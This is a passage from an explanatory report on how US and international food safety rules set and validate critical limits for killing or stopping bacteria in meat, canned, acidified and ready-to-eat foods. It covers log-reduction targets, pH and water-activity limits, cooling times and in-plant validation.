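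| Worst-case product | Reduction | Average survivors per serving | Chance of any survivor | Chance of more than four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poultry, 6.7 logs | 6.5 | 1.6 | 80% | 2.3% |
| Poultry, 6.7 logs | 7 | 0.5 | 39% | 0.017% |
| Beef, 6.2 logs | 6.5 | 0.5 | 39% | 0.017% |

The worst serving has a 39% chance of containing live Salmonella after a 7-log cook. FSIS still concluded that such a product "effectively, poses no health risk". It judged the options by the chance of more than four bacteria surviving, which is about 1 in 5,750 at 7 logs and 1 in 44 at 6.5. It gave no reason for choosing four.

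The conclusion is easier to accept because the worst case is rare. FSIS calculated that at most about 1% of 25-gram portions of ground poultry would be as contaminated as its dirtiest sample. About one in 55,000 servings made from meat with 1.3 cells per gram would contain a surviving cell.

The highest Salmonella count on about 4,200 beef carcasses was 240 cells per square centimetre. Each sample combined meat from three places on the carcass, and so few carcasses carried Salmonella that FSIS assumed all the cells came from one place. It therefore tripled the count to 720, and it assumed that a square centimetre of a thin cut weighs about a gram, which gives 720 cells per gram. That is half a log below the 2,300 found in chicken, so the worst case is 6.2 logs for beef and 6.7 for chicken. (The paper gives the gap as 2 logs, presumably a misprint for ½, because a 2-log gap would make beef's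 worst case 4.7.) If the target reduction for beef is also half a log lower, beef and poultry have the same chance of survivors.

The 7-log figure is older than this calculation. FSIS proposed it in 1996 for both beef and poultry, because the cooking times already in its regulations achieved it. Most commenters wanted 5 logs for everything. They expected few bacteria on incoming meat, and one pointed out that the outside of a roast, where most bacteria are, gets hotter than the middle. FSIS replied by citing the roasts on which Salmonella had survived at the dry surface, and added that a piece of heavily contaminated meat can end up anywhere inside a roast formed from chunks.

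One commenter took the highest beef count, 240, and multiplied it by a safety factor of 100. FSIS called such a factor arbitrary and preferred its own method, which ties the margin to the uncertainty in the count. That objection is reasonable, but FSIS also had to use judgment in choosing the percentile for its upper bound. The agency described 97.5% as a compromise between a higher percentile, which might give an unrealistic load, and a lower one, which real meat might exceed too often.

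The data also had gaps. The ground meat surveys missed some of the summer, when contamination may differ. The agency chose not to use counts from food that had caused outbreaks, because that food had often sat warm and its earlier bacteria counts were unknown.

The diced chicken plant cooks breast meat rather than ground chicken, so the worst case may not describe its product. FSIS's upper bound for whole carcasses was only about 900 cells per gram, which would require about 5.4 logs under the same tolerance. FSIS kept the ground poultry figure because it had obtained the carcass counts by rinsing birds and didn't know what share of the bacteria the rinse removed.

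### Alternative lethality

A plant with cleaner meat can ask for a lower target. FSIS calls this an alternative lethality, meaning a different, usually smaller, log reduction that gives the same probability that no live Salmonella remain in the finished product. The plant has to match the whole distribution of survivors that FSIS calculated for its worst case. If the chicken plant could prove that its dirtiest meat carried a tenth of FSIS's worst-case load, a 6-log cook would be enough.

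The 1999 rule requires more than statistical evidence that starting counts are low. The plant also needs scientific grounds to expect them to stay low, such as the way its suppliers raise and slaughter birds.

A plant can also keep the 7-log target and split it between steps. In an example from the rule, an antimicrobial spray achieves a 3-log reduction and cooking achieves the other 4. The plant should confirm the total by comparing Salmonella levels on the raw meat with levels after both steps, because the spray might make the surviving cells more resistant to heat, or the cells might grow between the steps.

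For cooked meat other than poultry, the 2021 cooking guideline describes two ways to justify a 5-log reduction. A plant can buy meat that its supplier has tested or treated, with documents for each lot. Or it can sample its raw material and show, with reasonable confidence, that less than 0.01% of it contains more than 10 cells per gram. A 5-log cook would then leave nearly all of the product with at most one cell per 10 kg. FSIS acknowledges that small plants may not be able to afford this much sampling, and it knew of no plant that had done it.

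Some poultry processors used the 7-log column FSIS had published for beef because their own target was also 7 logs, and they unintentionally fell short of it. FSIS warned in *Time-Temperature Tables for Cooking Ready-to-Eat Poultry Products* that Salmonella survives longer in poultry. At 140 °F (60 °C), the beef column gives 12 minutes, but chicken with 7% fat needs 29. Cooking the chicken for 12 minutes would reduce Salmonella by about 2.7 logs.

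### Where the target is 5 logs

Fully cooked hamburger patties have a lower standard than roast beef. The regulation lists times and temperatures that achieve a 5-log reduction in Salmonella. In 1999 FSIS said its surveys of raw ground meat suggested patties might need a larger reduction, and that it would propose a new standard. The 2021 guideline still gives 5 logs. A 5-log cook would leave about 16 surviving Salmonella per serving in FSIS's worst case for beef.

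Fruit and vegetable juice also has a 5-log standard, which the FDA set in a 2001 rule. Processors must achieve that reduction in the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to be in the juice, which in apple juice may be E. coli O157:H7 rather than Salmonella.

FSIS later estimated how many illnesses would occur under a 5-log standard for ready-to-eat (RTE) products. *Risk Assessment of Lethality Standards for RTE Meat and Poultry Products* (2005) starts with the bacteria in raw material and subtracts the required kill. It then adjusts for how well plants comply, growth in storage and reheating at home, and estimates how many people the remaining cells would make ill. The agency compared three policies.

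| Estimated salmonellosis cases a year | 5 logs for everything | 5 logs for dried, fermented and cured products only | 6.5 or 7 logs for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooked chicken nuggets, tenders and similar | 40,740 | 584 | 584 |
| Dried, fermented and cured products | 2,045 | 2,045 | 863 |
| All ready-to-eat meat and poultry | 66,720 | 3,150 | 1,970 |

Lowering the reduction from 7 logs to 5 multiplies the estimated number of cases by 70 for cooked chicken, but only by about 2.4 for shelf-stable products such as jerky and salami. Chilled cooked chicken is moist, so surviving bacteria can grow if the refrigerator is too warm, while shelf-stable products are too dry, salty or acidic for that. FSIS therefore accepts 5 logs for shelf-stable products without further justification, but requires extra evidence from a plant that wants to use 5 logs for roast beef.

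"Sufficient" is a generous word, because the lower standard for shelf-stable products accounts for nearly 1,200 extra cases a year, compared with about a million from all sources. Per kilogram, FSIS estimated that jerky at 5 logs causes almost 50 times as many cases as chicken nuggets at 7. FSIS defends 5 logs on the grounds that a stricter standard would help less than one would expect. An extra 1.5 logs should leave about a thirtieth of the surviving bacteria, but in the model it prevents only a little over half of the cases, perhaps because the model assumes that some plants would miss the stricter standard anyway.

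The estimates for patties are harder to use. At 5 logs, FSIS expected 1.5 cases per million kilograms, which is more than for chicken nuggets at 7 logs, but only 0.1 cases a year nationwide. Together, these figures imply that the country makes less than 100 tonnes of cooked patties a year, which looks far too low. FSIS acknowledges that its production data were poor, that its estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and that its ranking of products is not robust. The 70-fold gap for chicken is still large enough to take seriously, but a twofold gap is not.

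### Twelve logs for canned food

For low-acid food, canners by convention aim much higher, for a 12-log reduction in spores of Clostridium botulinum, the bacterium whose toxin causes botulism. At 121.1 °C (250 °F) the D-value of the spores is about 0.21 minutes, so the target takes 12 × 0.21 = 2.52 minutes. European guidance uses a D-value of 0.25 minutes, which gives 3 minutes. Canners call this heat treatment the "botulinum cook".

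The convention goes back to experiments that Esty and Meyer published in 1922. They collected 109 strains from soil, vegetables and botulism outbreaks, sealed the spores in glass tubes of phosphate buffer and heated them in an oil bath, according to a lecture for IFTPS, a professional body for heat-processing specialists. *Food Safety Objective Approach for Controlling Clostridium botulinum Growth and Toxin Production* (Anderson, Larkin and colleagues, 2011) traces the 12 logs to the 60 billion spores in those experiments. A 12-log reduction would cut 60 billion spores, or 10.8 logs, to an average of 0.06.

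A can of food holds far fewer than 60 billion *C. botulinum* spores. Surveys cited in ACMSF's *Occurrence, Growth and Survival* (ACMSF is the committee that advises the UK government on food microbiology) typically found 5 to 10 spores per kilogram in ingredients for chilled foods, and up to 1,200 in one vegetable product. A 500-gram can with 10 spores per kilogram would start with 5 spores. After a 12-log reduction, about one such can in 200 billion would contain a live spore.

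The food scientist Pflug therefore proposed setting a target for the remaining risk, a one in a billion chance of a surviving C. botulinum spore per can, instead of a fixed reduction. The can with 5 spores would need a 9.7-log reduction. A can of the worst vegetable product would start with 600 spores and need 11.8 logs, so 12 logs is less excessive than the 60 billion makes it seem. The industry has not adopted Pflug's approach.

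Peleg, who had earlier replaced the straight-line kill curve with a bent one, attributes the safety of canned food mainly to "gross overprocessing", which in his view makes the model irrelevant. Canners do often heat food for longer than the botulinum cook, because some harmless spores that spoil food are much harder to kill. Anderson and colleagues see more value in the margin, which they say may make up for a can that heats unusually slowly or an occasional mechanical or human error.

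Before a 2007 outbreak from canned chili sauce, investigators had linked only four US botulism outbreaks to faults in commercial canning, the last in 1974. Anderson and colleagues know of no botulism from a properly processed can. This record is strong evidence that the process is safe enough, but we can't tell from it how much of the 12-log reduction is necessary, because a nine- or ten-log process might have had the same record.

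FDA rules require commercial sterility, which means that the heated food contains no live microbes of public health significance and none that could grow in it during normal storage. The 12-log reduction is the industry's way of meeting that requirement, though many people believe the FDA mandates it. The figure applies only to heat. Bacillus cereus, another spore-former, is more resistant than C. botulinum to peroxyacetic acid, which manufacturers use to sterilise packaging, so a 12-log reduction in C. botulinum with that acid might leave B. cereus alive.

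### The food safety objective

The targets so far describe one step, but what matters to the customer is the number of bacteria in the food when they eat it. An international commission of food microbiologists, the ICMSF, proposed regulating that number directly, and Codex later adopted the idea. A food safety objective (FSO) is the maximum frequency or concentration of a hazard in food at the moment of consumption that is consistent with the level of protection a country has chosen. A process meets it if:

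H0 − ΣR + ΣI ≤ FSO

H0 is the starting load, ΣR is the total reduction, and ΣI is the total increase from growth or new contamination, all in log units.

Suppose the objective for cooked chicken is at most one Salmonella cell per 100 g, or −2 log per gram. The raw chicken carries 10,000 cells per gram, so H0 is 4. A 7-log cook with no growth gives 4 − 7 + 0 = −3, and the chicken passes. If the survivors then grow a hundredfold in a warm refrigerator, the sum is 4 − 7 + 2 = −1, and the chicken fails.

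The plant could correct for the growth by cooking to 8 logs, although keeping the chicken cold would be more sensible. Extra cooking does not remove contamination that arrives afterwards. If a dirty slicer puts one cell on every 10 g of cooked chicken, the load is −1 log per gram however long the chicken was in the oven. FSIS left such contamination out of its risk assessment for the same reason. A sealed can avoids both problems, so its load should be the same when somebody opens it as when it left the factory.

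With an objective, a regulator can compare processes as different as a long cook and high pressure. But the inequality adds up averages, while a dangerous serving comes from unusually contaminated meat or an unusually warm refrigerator. Anderson and colleagues therefore also work examples with distributions instead of single figures.

### Who decides

Every target rests on both evidence and policy. For cooked poultry, the count of 2,300 and the survival data behind the cooking times are measurements. Other figures are assumptions or choices, including the percentile for the upper bound, the serving size and the tolerated chance of survivors. Changing one choice at a time in FSIS's calculation shows how much the target depends on each.

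| Change to the poultry calculation | Required log reduction |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| Use a 90% upper bound instead of 97.5% | 6.8 |
| Take the count of 2,300 at face value | 5.8 |
| Use the typical countable sample instead of the dirtiest | 2.6 |
| Allow survivors in 1% of worst-case servings instead of 39% | 8.7 |

A more precise count of the dirtiest sample would shrink the 1.2-log allowance for error. But no experiment could show whether 39% or 1% is the right chance to accept, and that choice changes the target by 1.7 logs.

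Under Codex, a government authority chooses the level of protection. Anderson and colleagues stress that the choice has to fit regulatory policy and public opinion, so they left the objective for canned food blank. They also warn against stating the tolerated risk as a number of cases a year. A country that makes more cans would then need a stricter process or have to accept more illness, even though a customer opening a can faces the same risk in either country.

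In the United States, FSIS sets the required log reduction for meat and poultry. Some companies asked to set their own standards, arguing that HACCP already makes them responsible for their own plans. FSIS refused because that would leave too little accountability for the result. The chicken plant can aim for more than 7 logs, but it can't decide by itself to aim for less and leave customers with more surviving bacteria.

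FSIS also applies a stricter rule to the finished food than its log-reduction calculation implies. If it finds any live Salmonella in a ready-to-eat product, the product is legally adulterated, even if the plant achieved the full 7-log reduction.

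## Limits on acidity, water activity and cooling that stop growth

Bacterial growth in a food adds to the ΣI term of the food safety objective. Plants control this growth with critical limits that don't need to kill the bacteria. The diced chicken plant needs such a limit for chilling, when spores that survived the oven can multiply in warm, moist food with few competing bacteria.

Growth before cooking can also do harm. Staphylococcus aureus, which people and animals carry on their skin, makes a toxin in food that causes vomiting and survives cooking. If S. aureus grows enough in raw meat, the meat can make people ill even after cooking has killed every cell.

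### Acidity

A food's pH measures its acidity on a logarithmic scale, and each one-unit drop means a tenfold rise in hydrogen ion concentration. American rules set their main limit at pH 4.6 to stop C. botulinum from growing. Moist food above that limit counts as low-acid, and canners usually give it the 12-log botulinum cook. They can heat food with a pH of 4.6 or below far more gently, because surviving spores can't grow in it.

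The FDA has a separate rule for pickles and other low-acid foods that producers make safe by adding acid. *An Examination of the Acidified Foods Rule* (Balestrini, Bresnahan and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a petition from the pickle makers' trade association. The FDA issued the first version in 1976, noting that home-canned pickled vegetables had caused 29 reported botulism outbreaks between 1899 and 1964. From 1972 to 1975, commercial peppers and marinated mushrooms caused two more outbreaks, and there were 36 recalls, 34 of them for improper acidification.

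The FDA accepted that C. botulinum spores don't grow at pH 4.8 or below, and it set the limit at 4.6 to leave a margin of 0.2, or about 1.6 times the hydrogen ion concentration. FSIS puts the growth limit at 4.7 for the type of C. botulinum that occurs in meat, which would halve the margin to 0.1.

The error of an ordinary pH meter can take up much of the remaining margin. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acidified Foods* (2019) puts the accuracy of most meters at about 0.1 pH units and of better ones at about 0.01. The operator adjusts the meter in a buffer solution of pH 4.0, checks it in a second buffer such as pH 7.0, brings the sample to 25 °C and takes two readings, which should agree. Producers can use indicator dyes or paper instead only if the food is at pH 4.0 or below, where a small error matters less.

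The limit applies to the equilibrium pH, which the food reaches once the acid has spread evenly through it. In a new jar of pickled peppers, the brine is much more acidic than the middle of a pepper. To find the equilibrium pH, a technician blends the jar's entire contents and measures the pH of the paste. This doesn't show how long intact peppers take to reach that pH. Balestrini and colleagues describe measuring that time by opening jars at intervals, separating the liquid from the solids, and blending and testing each kind of solid, until every component is within 0.1 of the final pH.

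The delay can be dangerous. FSIS found 100 to 10,000 cells per gram of C. perfringens, a spore-forming bacterium that causes diarrhoea, in chitterlings (pig intestines) from plants that relied on an acidic brine. The plants had assumed that the brine brought the chitterlings down to pH 4.6 immediately. The drop could take several hours, while the meat was cooling through the temperatures at which the bacteria grow.

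Balestrini and colleagues would therefore exempt many foods that reach equilibrium quickly, such as those with solid pieces thin enough to do so within two hours. Two of the authors work for PepsiCo and Kraft Heinz, and such companies would have fewer processes to register. The history supports their proposal, though, since every outbreak and recall the FDA cited when it wrote the rules involved solid pieces of low-acid food.

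Shelf-stable acidified foods still need heating, because active cells of other pathogens can survive acid at this level. Heating must reduce those pathogens by 5 logs, according to *Thermal Processing of Acidified Foods with pH 4.1 to pH 4.6* (Breidt, Kay and colleagues, 2014). The team found that published research could not support critical limits for that pH range, so it ran heating experiments to supply them.

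It is less certain that pH 4.6 stops toxin from forming in every food. On a food safety forum, Zeeshan (2019) quoted a research abstract reporting that C. botulinum grew and formed toxin below pH 4.6 in mixtures with at least 3% soya or milk protein. Another member replied that the rarity of botulism supports the limit. That is reasonable, but most acidified foods are vegetables, so their record is weak evidence about acidified foods rich in protein.

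The pH that stops growth also depends on the type of acid. *Growth Limiting pH, Water Activity, and Temperature for Neurotoxigenic Strains* covers *Clostridium butyricum*, a spoilage organism. Some of its strains make botulinum toxin and have caused botulism through fermented soybeans in China and a chickpea snack in India. In broth acidified with hydrochloric acid, two toxin-forming strains grew at pH values down to 4.2. With acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, they stopped at 4.8.

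Weak acids such as acetic acid do more than lower the pH. A molecule that has not yet released its hydrogen ion can pass through the cell's membrane and release it inside. The share of molecules in that form is:

1 / (1 + 10^(pH − pKa))

Each acid has a fixed pKa, which is about 4.76 for acetic acid. At pH 4.6, about 59% of the acetic acid is in the undissociated form that can enter cells, and at pH 6 only about 5% is. Vinegar therefore protects food better than hydrochloric acid does at the same pH.

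### Water activity

Water activity is the vapour pressure of the water in a food divided by that of pure water at the same temperature. Salt and sugar lower it by binding water. To measure it, a technician seals a sample in a small cup, waits until the air above it reaches equilibrium, and measures the humidity of that air. A relative humidity of 85% means a water activity of 0.85. The technician calibrates the meter with salt solutions of known water activity.

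A food can look wet and still have a low water activity. *Validation of brownie baking step for controlling Salmonella and Listeria monocytogenes* (Unger, Channaiah and colleagues, 2021) reports a water activity of 0.822 for raw brownie batter, which is high in sugar. After baking and cooling, the crumb was at 0.658 and the crust at 0.532, so a sample that mixed the two would not have given the water activity of either. Low water activity doesn't make a food sterile. Salmonella and Listeria can't grow in flour, but they can survive in it for months or years.

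The US rules for acidified and low-acid canned foods apply only above a water activity of 0.85. The regulation gives no reason for the figure, but it was probably chosen because of S. aureus. FSIS reports that S. aureus can grow at 0.86 in the presence of air, whereas C. botulinum and C. perfringens stop growing at 0.93. Stopping the growth of S. aureus also prevents illness from its toxin, because the bacteria have to reach high numbers before they make enough to cause illness.

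That leaves a margin of 0.08 against C. botulinum but only 0.01 against S. aureus, which a slightly inaccurate meter could erase. FSIS has a looser limit for plants that want to control only the two spore-formers during cooling. The whole product must reach any one of three values before cooling: pH 4.6, a water activity of 0.93, or salt that makes up 10% of the combined weight of salt and water. The water activity limit of 0.93 has no margin. FSIS's list allows "0.93 or less", but elsewhere in the same guideline it calls for a value below 0.93.

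### Several weak barriers at once

Few people want to eat chicken at pH 4.6 or ham with 10% brine, so producers often combine milder conditions that would not stop growth individually. Country ham has an average water activity of about 0.88, too high to stop S. aureus from growing, but FSIS considers it shelf-stable because salt and nitrite help prevent growth.

The European Union writes such a combination into law for Listeria monocytogenes. Regulation 2073/2005, as *Assessing Listeria monocytogenes Growth in Artificially Inoculated Sea-Farmed Product* summarises it, treats a ready-to-eat food as unable to support Listeria growth if it meets any of these conditions:

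- a pH of 4.4 or below
- a water activity of 0.92 or below
- a pH of 5.0 or below together with a water activity of 0.94 or below
- a shelf life under five days

Such a food may contain up to 100 Listeria cells per gram throughout its shelf life, or 2,500 in a 25-gram sample. For other foods, the producer has to show that Listeria will stay under that limit. Otherwise, a 25-gram sample must contain no detectable Listeria. Until recently, this stricter test applied when the food left the plant. *Growth Rate Determination of Listeria monocytogenes in Ready-To-Eat Fish Products* describes an amendment that took effect in July 2026, under which the test applies for as long as the food is on sale. In the United States, FSIS treats any detectable Listeria in ready-to-eat meat as adulteration, whether or not the bacteria could grow there.

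Published growth limits for Listeria differ too much to show how much margin the EU figures contain. *Listeria monocytogenes Assessment in a Ready-to-Eat Salad Shelf-Life Study* takes minimum values of pH 4.2 and water activity 0.93 from the EU reference laboratory's guidance. *Presence of Listeria monocytogenes in Mediterranean-Style Dry Fermented Sausages* gives 4.5 and 0.92. If the first pair is right, Listeria might still grow in a food at pH 4.4, which the law treats as too acidic for it. Such minimum values usually come from tests in which all other conditions suit the bacteria, so growth at that pH in a refrigerator would probably be very slow.

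The combined condition also has odd edges.

| pH | Water activity | Does the EU rule treat it as supporting growth? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 0.98 | No |
| 4.5 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 5.0 | 0.94 | No |
| 5.0 | 0.96 | Yes |

The boundary between growth and no growth is a curve along which slightly more acid offsets slightly higher water activity. The law approximates this curve with stepped limits, which are easier to check but misclassify some foods.

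Microbiologists estimate the curve with models. Snoeck, Koukou and Dalgaard (2026), in *Proteolytic Clostridium botulinum (group I)*, tested one that covers eleven factors, including temperature, pH, salt and several acids. It starts from a growth rate of 2.5 per hour at 37 °C, at which the population doubles every 17 minutes, and multiplies that rate by a value for each factor, from 1 (no effect) to 0 (no growth). If three factors each halve the rate, the population doubles only every 2.2 hours. Another quantity, ψ, measures how strongly the factors reinforce each other. At a ψ of 1 or more, the model predicts no growth, even if no single factor would prevent it. Producers who use the model to design recipes aim for a ψ of 2 to stay well away from the boundary.

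The team compared the model with 962 published experiments in which researchers had put C. botulinum spores into food and waited for toxin. The dangerous error is to predict no toxin where toxin appeared, and the model made it in one of 494 results (0.2%) for meat, vegetables and other non-dairy foods. On average, it predicted that toxin would form in about half the time it actually took, which is an error on the safe side.

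In dairy foods, the model made the dangerous error in 26% of 312 results. Calcium in cheese binds citric and lactic acid, so less acid was available to stop the bacteria than the model assumed. After the team changed how the model handles those acids, it did not make that error in any of 144 dairy results. That is encouraging, but the team had already seen where the first version failed, so a new set of cheeses would be a harder test.

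Laboratory limits can also be stricter than real food requires. Food Safety Magazine cites a study in which 3% salt stopped C. perfringens from growing in beef and ham during 21 hours of cooling, although the limit in laboratory broth is 7%. The broth was kept at an ideal temperature for growth while the meat was cooling, so a producer can't apply the 3% limit to meat that stays warm.

### The hours before the food is safe

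Time limits control bacteria while food passes through temperatures that suit them. FSIS tells plants that fully cook meat to let it spend no more than six hours between 50 and 130 °F (10 and 54 °C) while it heats up. The limit is based on the growth of S. aureus. Raw meat usually carries about 100 cells per gram, or 2 logs, and illness becomes possible at about 5 logs, when the bacteria can make enough toxin. If they grow by no more than 2 logs, the count reaches about 4 logs at most, which leaves a margin of 1 log.

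Two logs of growth is 6.6 doublings, so the bacteria stay within the limit over six hours if they double no more than once every 54 minutes on average. They double faster than that at the temperatures where they grow best, but a piece of meat spends only part of the six hours at those temperatures. Diced chicken passes through the whole range in minutes. Large hams and briskets may take longer than six hours, however fast the plant tries to heat them. FSIS lets plants cook such products without the time limit until researchers have better data. This is practical, but it leaves the largest pieces with the least evidence.

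Fermented sausage needs a different limit because producers keep it warm on purpose, for a day or more, while harmless bacteria turn sugar into lactic acid. S. aureus can grow until the acid builds up. FSIS points these plants to the American Meat Institute's guidelines, which count degree-hours:

degree-hours = sum of (chamber temperature in °F − 60) × hours, until the sausage reaches pH 5.3

The count starts at 60 °F (16 °C) because S. aureus hardly grows below that temperature. The total must stay under 1,200 if the chamber never reaches 90 °F, under 1,000 if its highest temperature is between 90 and 100 °F, and under 900 if the chamber gets hotter than that.

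Suppose a salami spends 24 hours at 75 °F and then 16 hours at 95 °F before it reaches pH 5.3. The first stage adds 15 × 24 = 360 degree-hours and the second adds 35 × 16 = 560, for a total of 920, which is under the limit of 1,000. If the starter culture works slowly and the sausage needs three more hours at 95 °F, the total rises to 1,025 and the batch fails. The formula treats each extra degree as equally harmful, although growth speeds up more steeply than that. The lower limits for hotter chambers partly correct for this. Degree-hours apply only to S. aureus. They don't measure whether fermentation kills enough Salmonella or E. coli, which mattered in an outbreak from Lebanon bologna, a fermented beef sausage.

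A plant that exceeds a time limit can use a predictive model to estimate how much the bacteria grew. ComBase, a free online collection of data and models, is a common choice, but its models are not equally reliable. FSIS stopped recommending ComBase's S. aureus model because nobody had validated it, and switched to a Danish model called Staphtox. For C. perfringens in cooling meat, Food Safety Magazine reports that ComBase's Perfringens Predictor is one of the two most accurate models. These models need the temperature of the product itself, so a plant that records only the oven's temperature may be unable to use them.

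### Cooling

The standard for cooling cooked poultry allows C. perfringens to grow by no more than 1 log and C. botulinum not at all. The limits differ because botulism is far more often fatal and the two bacteria cause illness in different ways. FSIS cites estimates of about 966,000 C. perfringens illnesses and 26 deaths a year in the United States, against 55 botulism illnesses and 9 deaths. C. perfringens makes people ill only if they swallow very large numbers of live cells, while C. botulinum makes its toxin in the food, sometimes after little growth. In 15 experiments that Snoeck and colleagues examined, toxin appeared after 2.1 logs of growth on average, but after 0.8 in one case. FSIS treats any prediction above 0.3 logs, a single doubling, as growth.

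C. perfringens grows fastest at 109 to 117 °F (43 to 47 °C). If it doubled every 15 minutes there, it would reach the 1-log growth limit in 50 minutes. The cooling tables therefore set a separate limit for the early hours of cooling. These are some of FSIS's options for fully cooked products.

| Condition | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 126 to 80 °F in 1.75 hours | 80 to 55 °F in 4.75 hours, then on to 40 °F |
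| pH 6.0 or below | 126 to 80 °F in 2.25 hours | 80 to 55 °F in 3.75 hours, then on to 40 °F |
| pH 5.8 or below | 126 to 80 °F in 2.75 hours | 80 to 55 °F in 3.25 hours, then on to 40 °F |
| Enough nitrite, plus ascorbate or erythorbate to help it work | 130 to 80 °F in 5 hours | 80 to 45 °F in 10 hours |
| Water activity 0.92 or below | 120 to 40 °F in 20 hours, falling continuously | None |

Each 0.2 drop in pH gives the plant another half hour in the first stage, although pH 6.0 is not nearly low enough to stop growth by itself. In one of the experiments that Snoeck and colleagues collected, grilled chicken breast had a pH of 5.9 and a water activity of 0.997. The diced chicken plant could therefore try to use the limits in the second row, but it would have to show that the pH of its meat never rises above 6.0. It might find it simpler to spread the dice thinly and meet the limits in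 the first row, since dice in a deep bin can cool as slowly as a roast.

Industry scientists have long argued that the 1-log allowance is too strict. Writing in Food Safety Magazine, the consultant Peter Taormina reports the criticism that FSIS overestimated the number of spores in the 1990s because its laboratories did not heat the raw samples first, and so counted active cells that cooking would have killed. He also cites a government risk assessment that attributes most C. perfringens illness from these products to poor storage in shops and homes, and little to cooling in plants. In response, FSIS cites an outbreak from a commercial turkey loaf in 2000 and newer data showing that raw meat can carry 3 to 4 logs of the bacterium. One log of growth would bring that to 4 or 5 logs. FSIS's guideline puts the level that causes illness at 5 logs in one place and 6 in another, so the margin may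 be anywhere from 0 to 2 logs.

Large turkey breasts and roasts formed from pieces can't cool fast enough for any of the rows without special ingredients. FSIS still accepts its 1999 limit for them, which is cooling from 120 to 55 °F in six hours, with no separate limit on the first stage. FSIS's guideline reports that three to four hours between 120 and 80 °F can allow 2 to 3 logs of growth.

In 2021, FSIS had laboratories test beef, poultry and pork from shops in eight states to see whether the older, looser limit was causing harm. According to Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS Finds Appendix B Guidance for Cooling to Control Clostridium perfringens* (2023), one beef sample contained about 12 cells per gram and the rest had too few to count. FSIS kept the limit.

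The survey is good evidence that the meat on sale was safe to eat. It is weaker evidence about cooling, because active C. perfringens cells die off in a refrigerator, and a roast that cooled too slowly could have a low count by the time it reached a shop. In its guideline, FSIS tells plants that product tests can't support a cooling process, because the results don't show how much growth the process allowed.

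## Validating a limit on paper and in the plant

The diced chicken plant took its 165 °F limit from an FSIS table based on experiments with small samples of ground poultry. To rely on the table, the plant needs evidence that the table applies to diced breast meat in a hot-air oven, and that its oven and staff can meet the table's conditions day after day. US meat and poultry rules require both. FSIS calls evidence that a limit should work "scientific support" and evidence that the plant can achieve it "in-plant data."

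### Finding a study that fits

Most plants don't have to do their own research. FSIS accepts its own published tables, journal articles, graduate theses, computer models that predict how bacteria grow or die, and trade associations' best-practice guides. The source a plant chooses must identify the product, the hazard, the size of the reduction and every condition that produced it.

These conditions are the critical operating parameters. They include time and temperature, but humidity, pH, water pressure, the strength of an acid wash and the share of the surface it reaches can matter just as much. Researchers may measure conditions that make no difference and hold constant one that does, so FSIS advises plants to check a paper's methods section for what the researchers varied, what they kept fixed and where on the product they took their measurements. University advice leaflets often leave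 out some of these details, so a plant that uses one should also have the original article on file.

A sound study may not apply to a plant's product or pathogen. If a study achieved a 5-log reduction of E. coli O157:H7 in apple cider, a beef plant can't use it to claim the same reduction. A plant that sprays carcasses with lactic acid to control E. coli needs data on E. coli, because an acid's effect depends on the bacteria and on which animal the meat comes from. For cooking, however, FSIS lets plants use Salmonella data for most other pathogens.

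In March 2011, investigators linked an outbreak of E. coli O157:H7 to Lebanon bologna, a fermented beef sausage. The maker had on file a study in which researchers packed raw bologna mix into sealed glass tubes 27 mm wide and heated them in a well-controlled water bath. The plant packed its mix into casings 52 to 119 mm wide that let moisture through, and put them in a large smokehouse with a single, poorly controlled source of heat and humidity. FSIS's *HACCP Systems Validation Training* presents the study and the plant's process side by side for inspectors.

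The time heat takes to reach the centre of a cylinder grows roughly with the square of its width. Even in an equally good heater, the narrowest sausage would have taken nearly 4 times as long to warm as the tube, and the widest about 19 times as long. FSIS concluded that the difference in size and casing probably meant fewer bacteria died than in the study.

A plant should normally copy a study's values exactly, though small differences can be harmless. One widely used paper gives 44.6 °F (7 °C) as the lowest temperature at which Salmonella grows. FSIS lets a cold store round that up to 45 °F because the bacteria grow hardly any faster at that temperature. Rounding a pH or water activity in the same way could make a real difference. Exceeding the study's values isn't always safer. Above a certain concentration, an antimicrobial wash kills no more bacteria, and a hotter oven may dry the surface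 of the meat before the bacteria on it are dead.

If a plant departs from the study, it should write down why the change does no harm. FSIS gives the example of a jerky maker that lengthens one cooking stage from 60 to 90 minutes and raises the final drying temperature from 170 to 175 °F. The maker cites a research summary that explicitly allows a longer or hotter process if nothing else changes.

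A small plant without a microbiologist can turn to a process authority, a person or organisation with expert knowledge of how a process controls bacteria. University food scientists and specialist laboratories often do this work. A canning plant must have a process authority's schedule for each meat or poultry product before making any for sale, and the authority must evaluate any change that might weaken the process. Outside canning, an authority might explain why a plant's process should work at least as well as the one in a study. The authority has to cite established science or published data, because FSIS doesn't accept expert opinion alone.

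### Ninety days of production

A plant has 90 days from the start of commercial production to collect its in-plant data. A large plant operates on about 60 of them. Many small plants don't operate daily, so FSIS recommends records from at least 13 production days, and a plant that can't collect 13 days of records in time can ask for an extension. A fault that occurs at random on one day in twenty has about a 50% chance of being absent from 13 days of records, and about a 5% chance of being absent from 60.

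The plant needs data on at least one product from each process category, and FSIS wants it to choose a difficult one, such as the fattest or thickest. The chicken plant might therefore run its largest dice on a fully loaded belt and probe pieces from the coldest part of the oven. During the 90 days, it measures more often than it will later, and it uses the results to decide how often to measure after that.

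If a plant follows a study that measured how many bacteria the process kills, it only has to show that it meets the study's critical operating parameters. If it changes those parameters without a justification, or if the study contains no bacterial counts, it has to collect its own microbiological data or find a study that supports its actual process. A plant can usually sell its product during the 90-day validation period, but it can't sell a ready-to-eat product that still lacks microbiological evidence, because it can't yet show that the food is safe to eat without further cooking.

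Plants resisted even these requirements. The first draft of the guidance, in 2010, drew more than 2,000 comments, with particular concern about microbiological testing. Many later commenters objected to the cost, and one asked whether a plant with a good safety record could return to the old inspection system. FSIS refused and said many plants could use records they already kept. Its inspectors began checking the full validation requirements only in 2016, about twenty years after FSIS issued the rule.

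Where a plant takes its measurements matters as much as how many it takes. Water that is hot enough in the tank, or even at the nozzle, may not be hot enough when it hits the carcass.

In 2012, FSIS tests found E. coli O157:H7 and related toxin-producing strains more often in ground veal than in ground beef from other cattle. Its staff visited veal slaughterhouses and found workers hanging each carcass with both hind legs on a single hook, which kept sprays of acid or hot water from reaching every part. Beef-cutting plants had a similar problem on their conveyor belts, where workers stacked pieces of meat and folded long ones such as loins. FSIS thinks the poor coverage may have contributed to the contamination.

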